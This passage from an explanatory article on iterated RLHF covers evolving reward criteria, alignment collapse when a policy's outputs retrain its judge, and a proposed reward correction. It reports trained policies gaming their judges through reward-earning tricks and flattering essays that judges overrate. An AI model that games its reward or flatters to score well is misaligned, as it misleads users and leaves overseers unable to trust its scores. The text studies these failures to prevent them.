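The fourth row shows the results of using the final scoring system from the start, which tests whether that system is simply better. Starting with it did much worse in role-play and slightly worse in writing than reaching it gradually, which suggests that a scoring system has to suit the responses the policy currently writes. *Writing-RL* found something similar for reference responses: starting with the best ones did more harm than starting with weak ones.

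On writing tasks, tricks that earn undeserved reward appeared in 6.5% of responses after training with EvoRS and in 13.8% after training with fixed criteria. EvoRS also spread the scores for each prompt further apart, with a variance of 0.0025 instead of 0.0010. But high variance alone isn't a reliable sign of a good judge. In role-play, another method, RLER, had more than twice the variance of EvoRS, yet the policy it trained ended up worse than before reinforcement learning.

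### When the policy shapes its next judge

If a judge is trained on the policy's own responses, the policy influences what the judge learns next. Suppose the judge overrates flattering essays. The policy then writes more of them, and they make up a growing share of the pairs used to train the next judge. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining on such data can reinforce the judge's errors, and they call the result alignment collapse.

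They describe the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the judge is then fitted to the policy's data. The policy's full gradient then has two parts. One raises its reward under the present judge, and the other accounts for how its responses will change the next judge. Ordinary training uses only the first part, so it doesn't discourage responses that score well now but will score lower under the next judge.

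Their correction restores an approximation of the second part:

corrected reward = r − γ × (r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

r is the judge's score and U the response's true value. ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training the judge on this response would change its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a flattering essay has a score of 8 but a true value of 6, while for a sound essay both are 7.5. If γ × ‖∇r‖² is 0.5, the flattering essay's reward falls to 7 and the sound one now wins.

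Developers don't know U, so a second version uses the change in the judge's score since its last update. If the update lowered an essay's score from 9 to 8, the correction lowers its reward further, on the assumption that the essay is still overrated. Both versions depend on correct labels. If the people who label the pairs overrate flattery as much as the judge does, neither version can detect the error.

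In a small simulation with a known true value, the ordinary policy first approached the best solution and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds, using another copy of the model in place of human preferences. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The corrected version with access to the true preferences beat the ordinary policy by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The corrected version without that access won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

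The first version's larger lead is hard to interpret because that version, unlike ordinary training, used the true preferences to choose responses. The second comparison is fairer and modestly supports the correction. Neither comparison shows that ordinary training had collapsed.

Repeated retraining doesn't have to end in collapse, because correct labels for an overrated essay should lower its score. In the small simulations, collapse was most likely when the judge was too simple to represent the true preferences, and a larger judge substantially improved ordinary training. A simple judge may have to lose accuracy on some responses to fit the policy's latest ones. The language-model experiment also used a restricted judge, in which only the final layer could learn.

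*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a more favourable result from simulations with a known reward. Over-optimisation became less severe each round as the reward models came closer to the true reward. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. Together with Gauthier and colleagues' simulations, this suggests that renewing a judge usually helps if the judge is capable enough to learn from its corrections.

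Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach in that study, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised. The opposite approach is to continue from the latest policy and reset the reference to it. In the earlier example of a judge that slightly overrates flattering essays, starting each round from the original model with the same β would keep such essays rare, even if no new judge corrected the error. But the policy would have to relearn its real improvements every round, and could never move further from the original model than one round allows.
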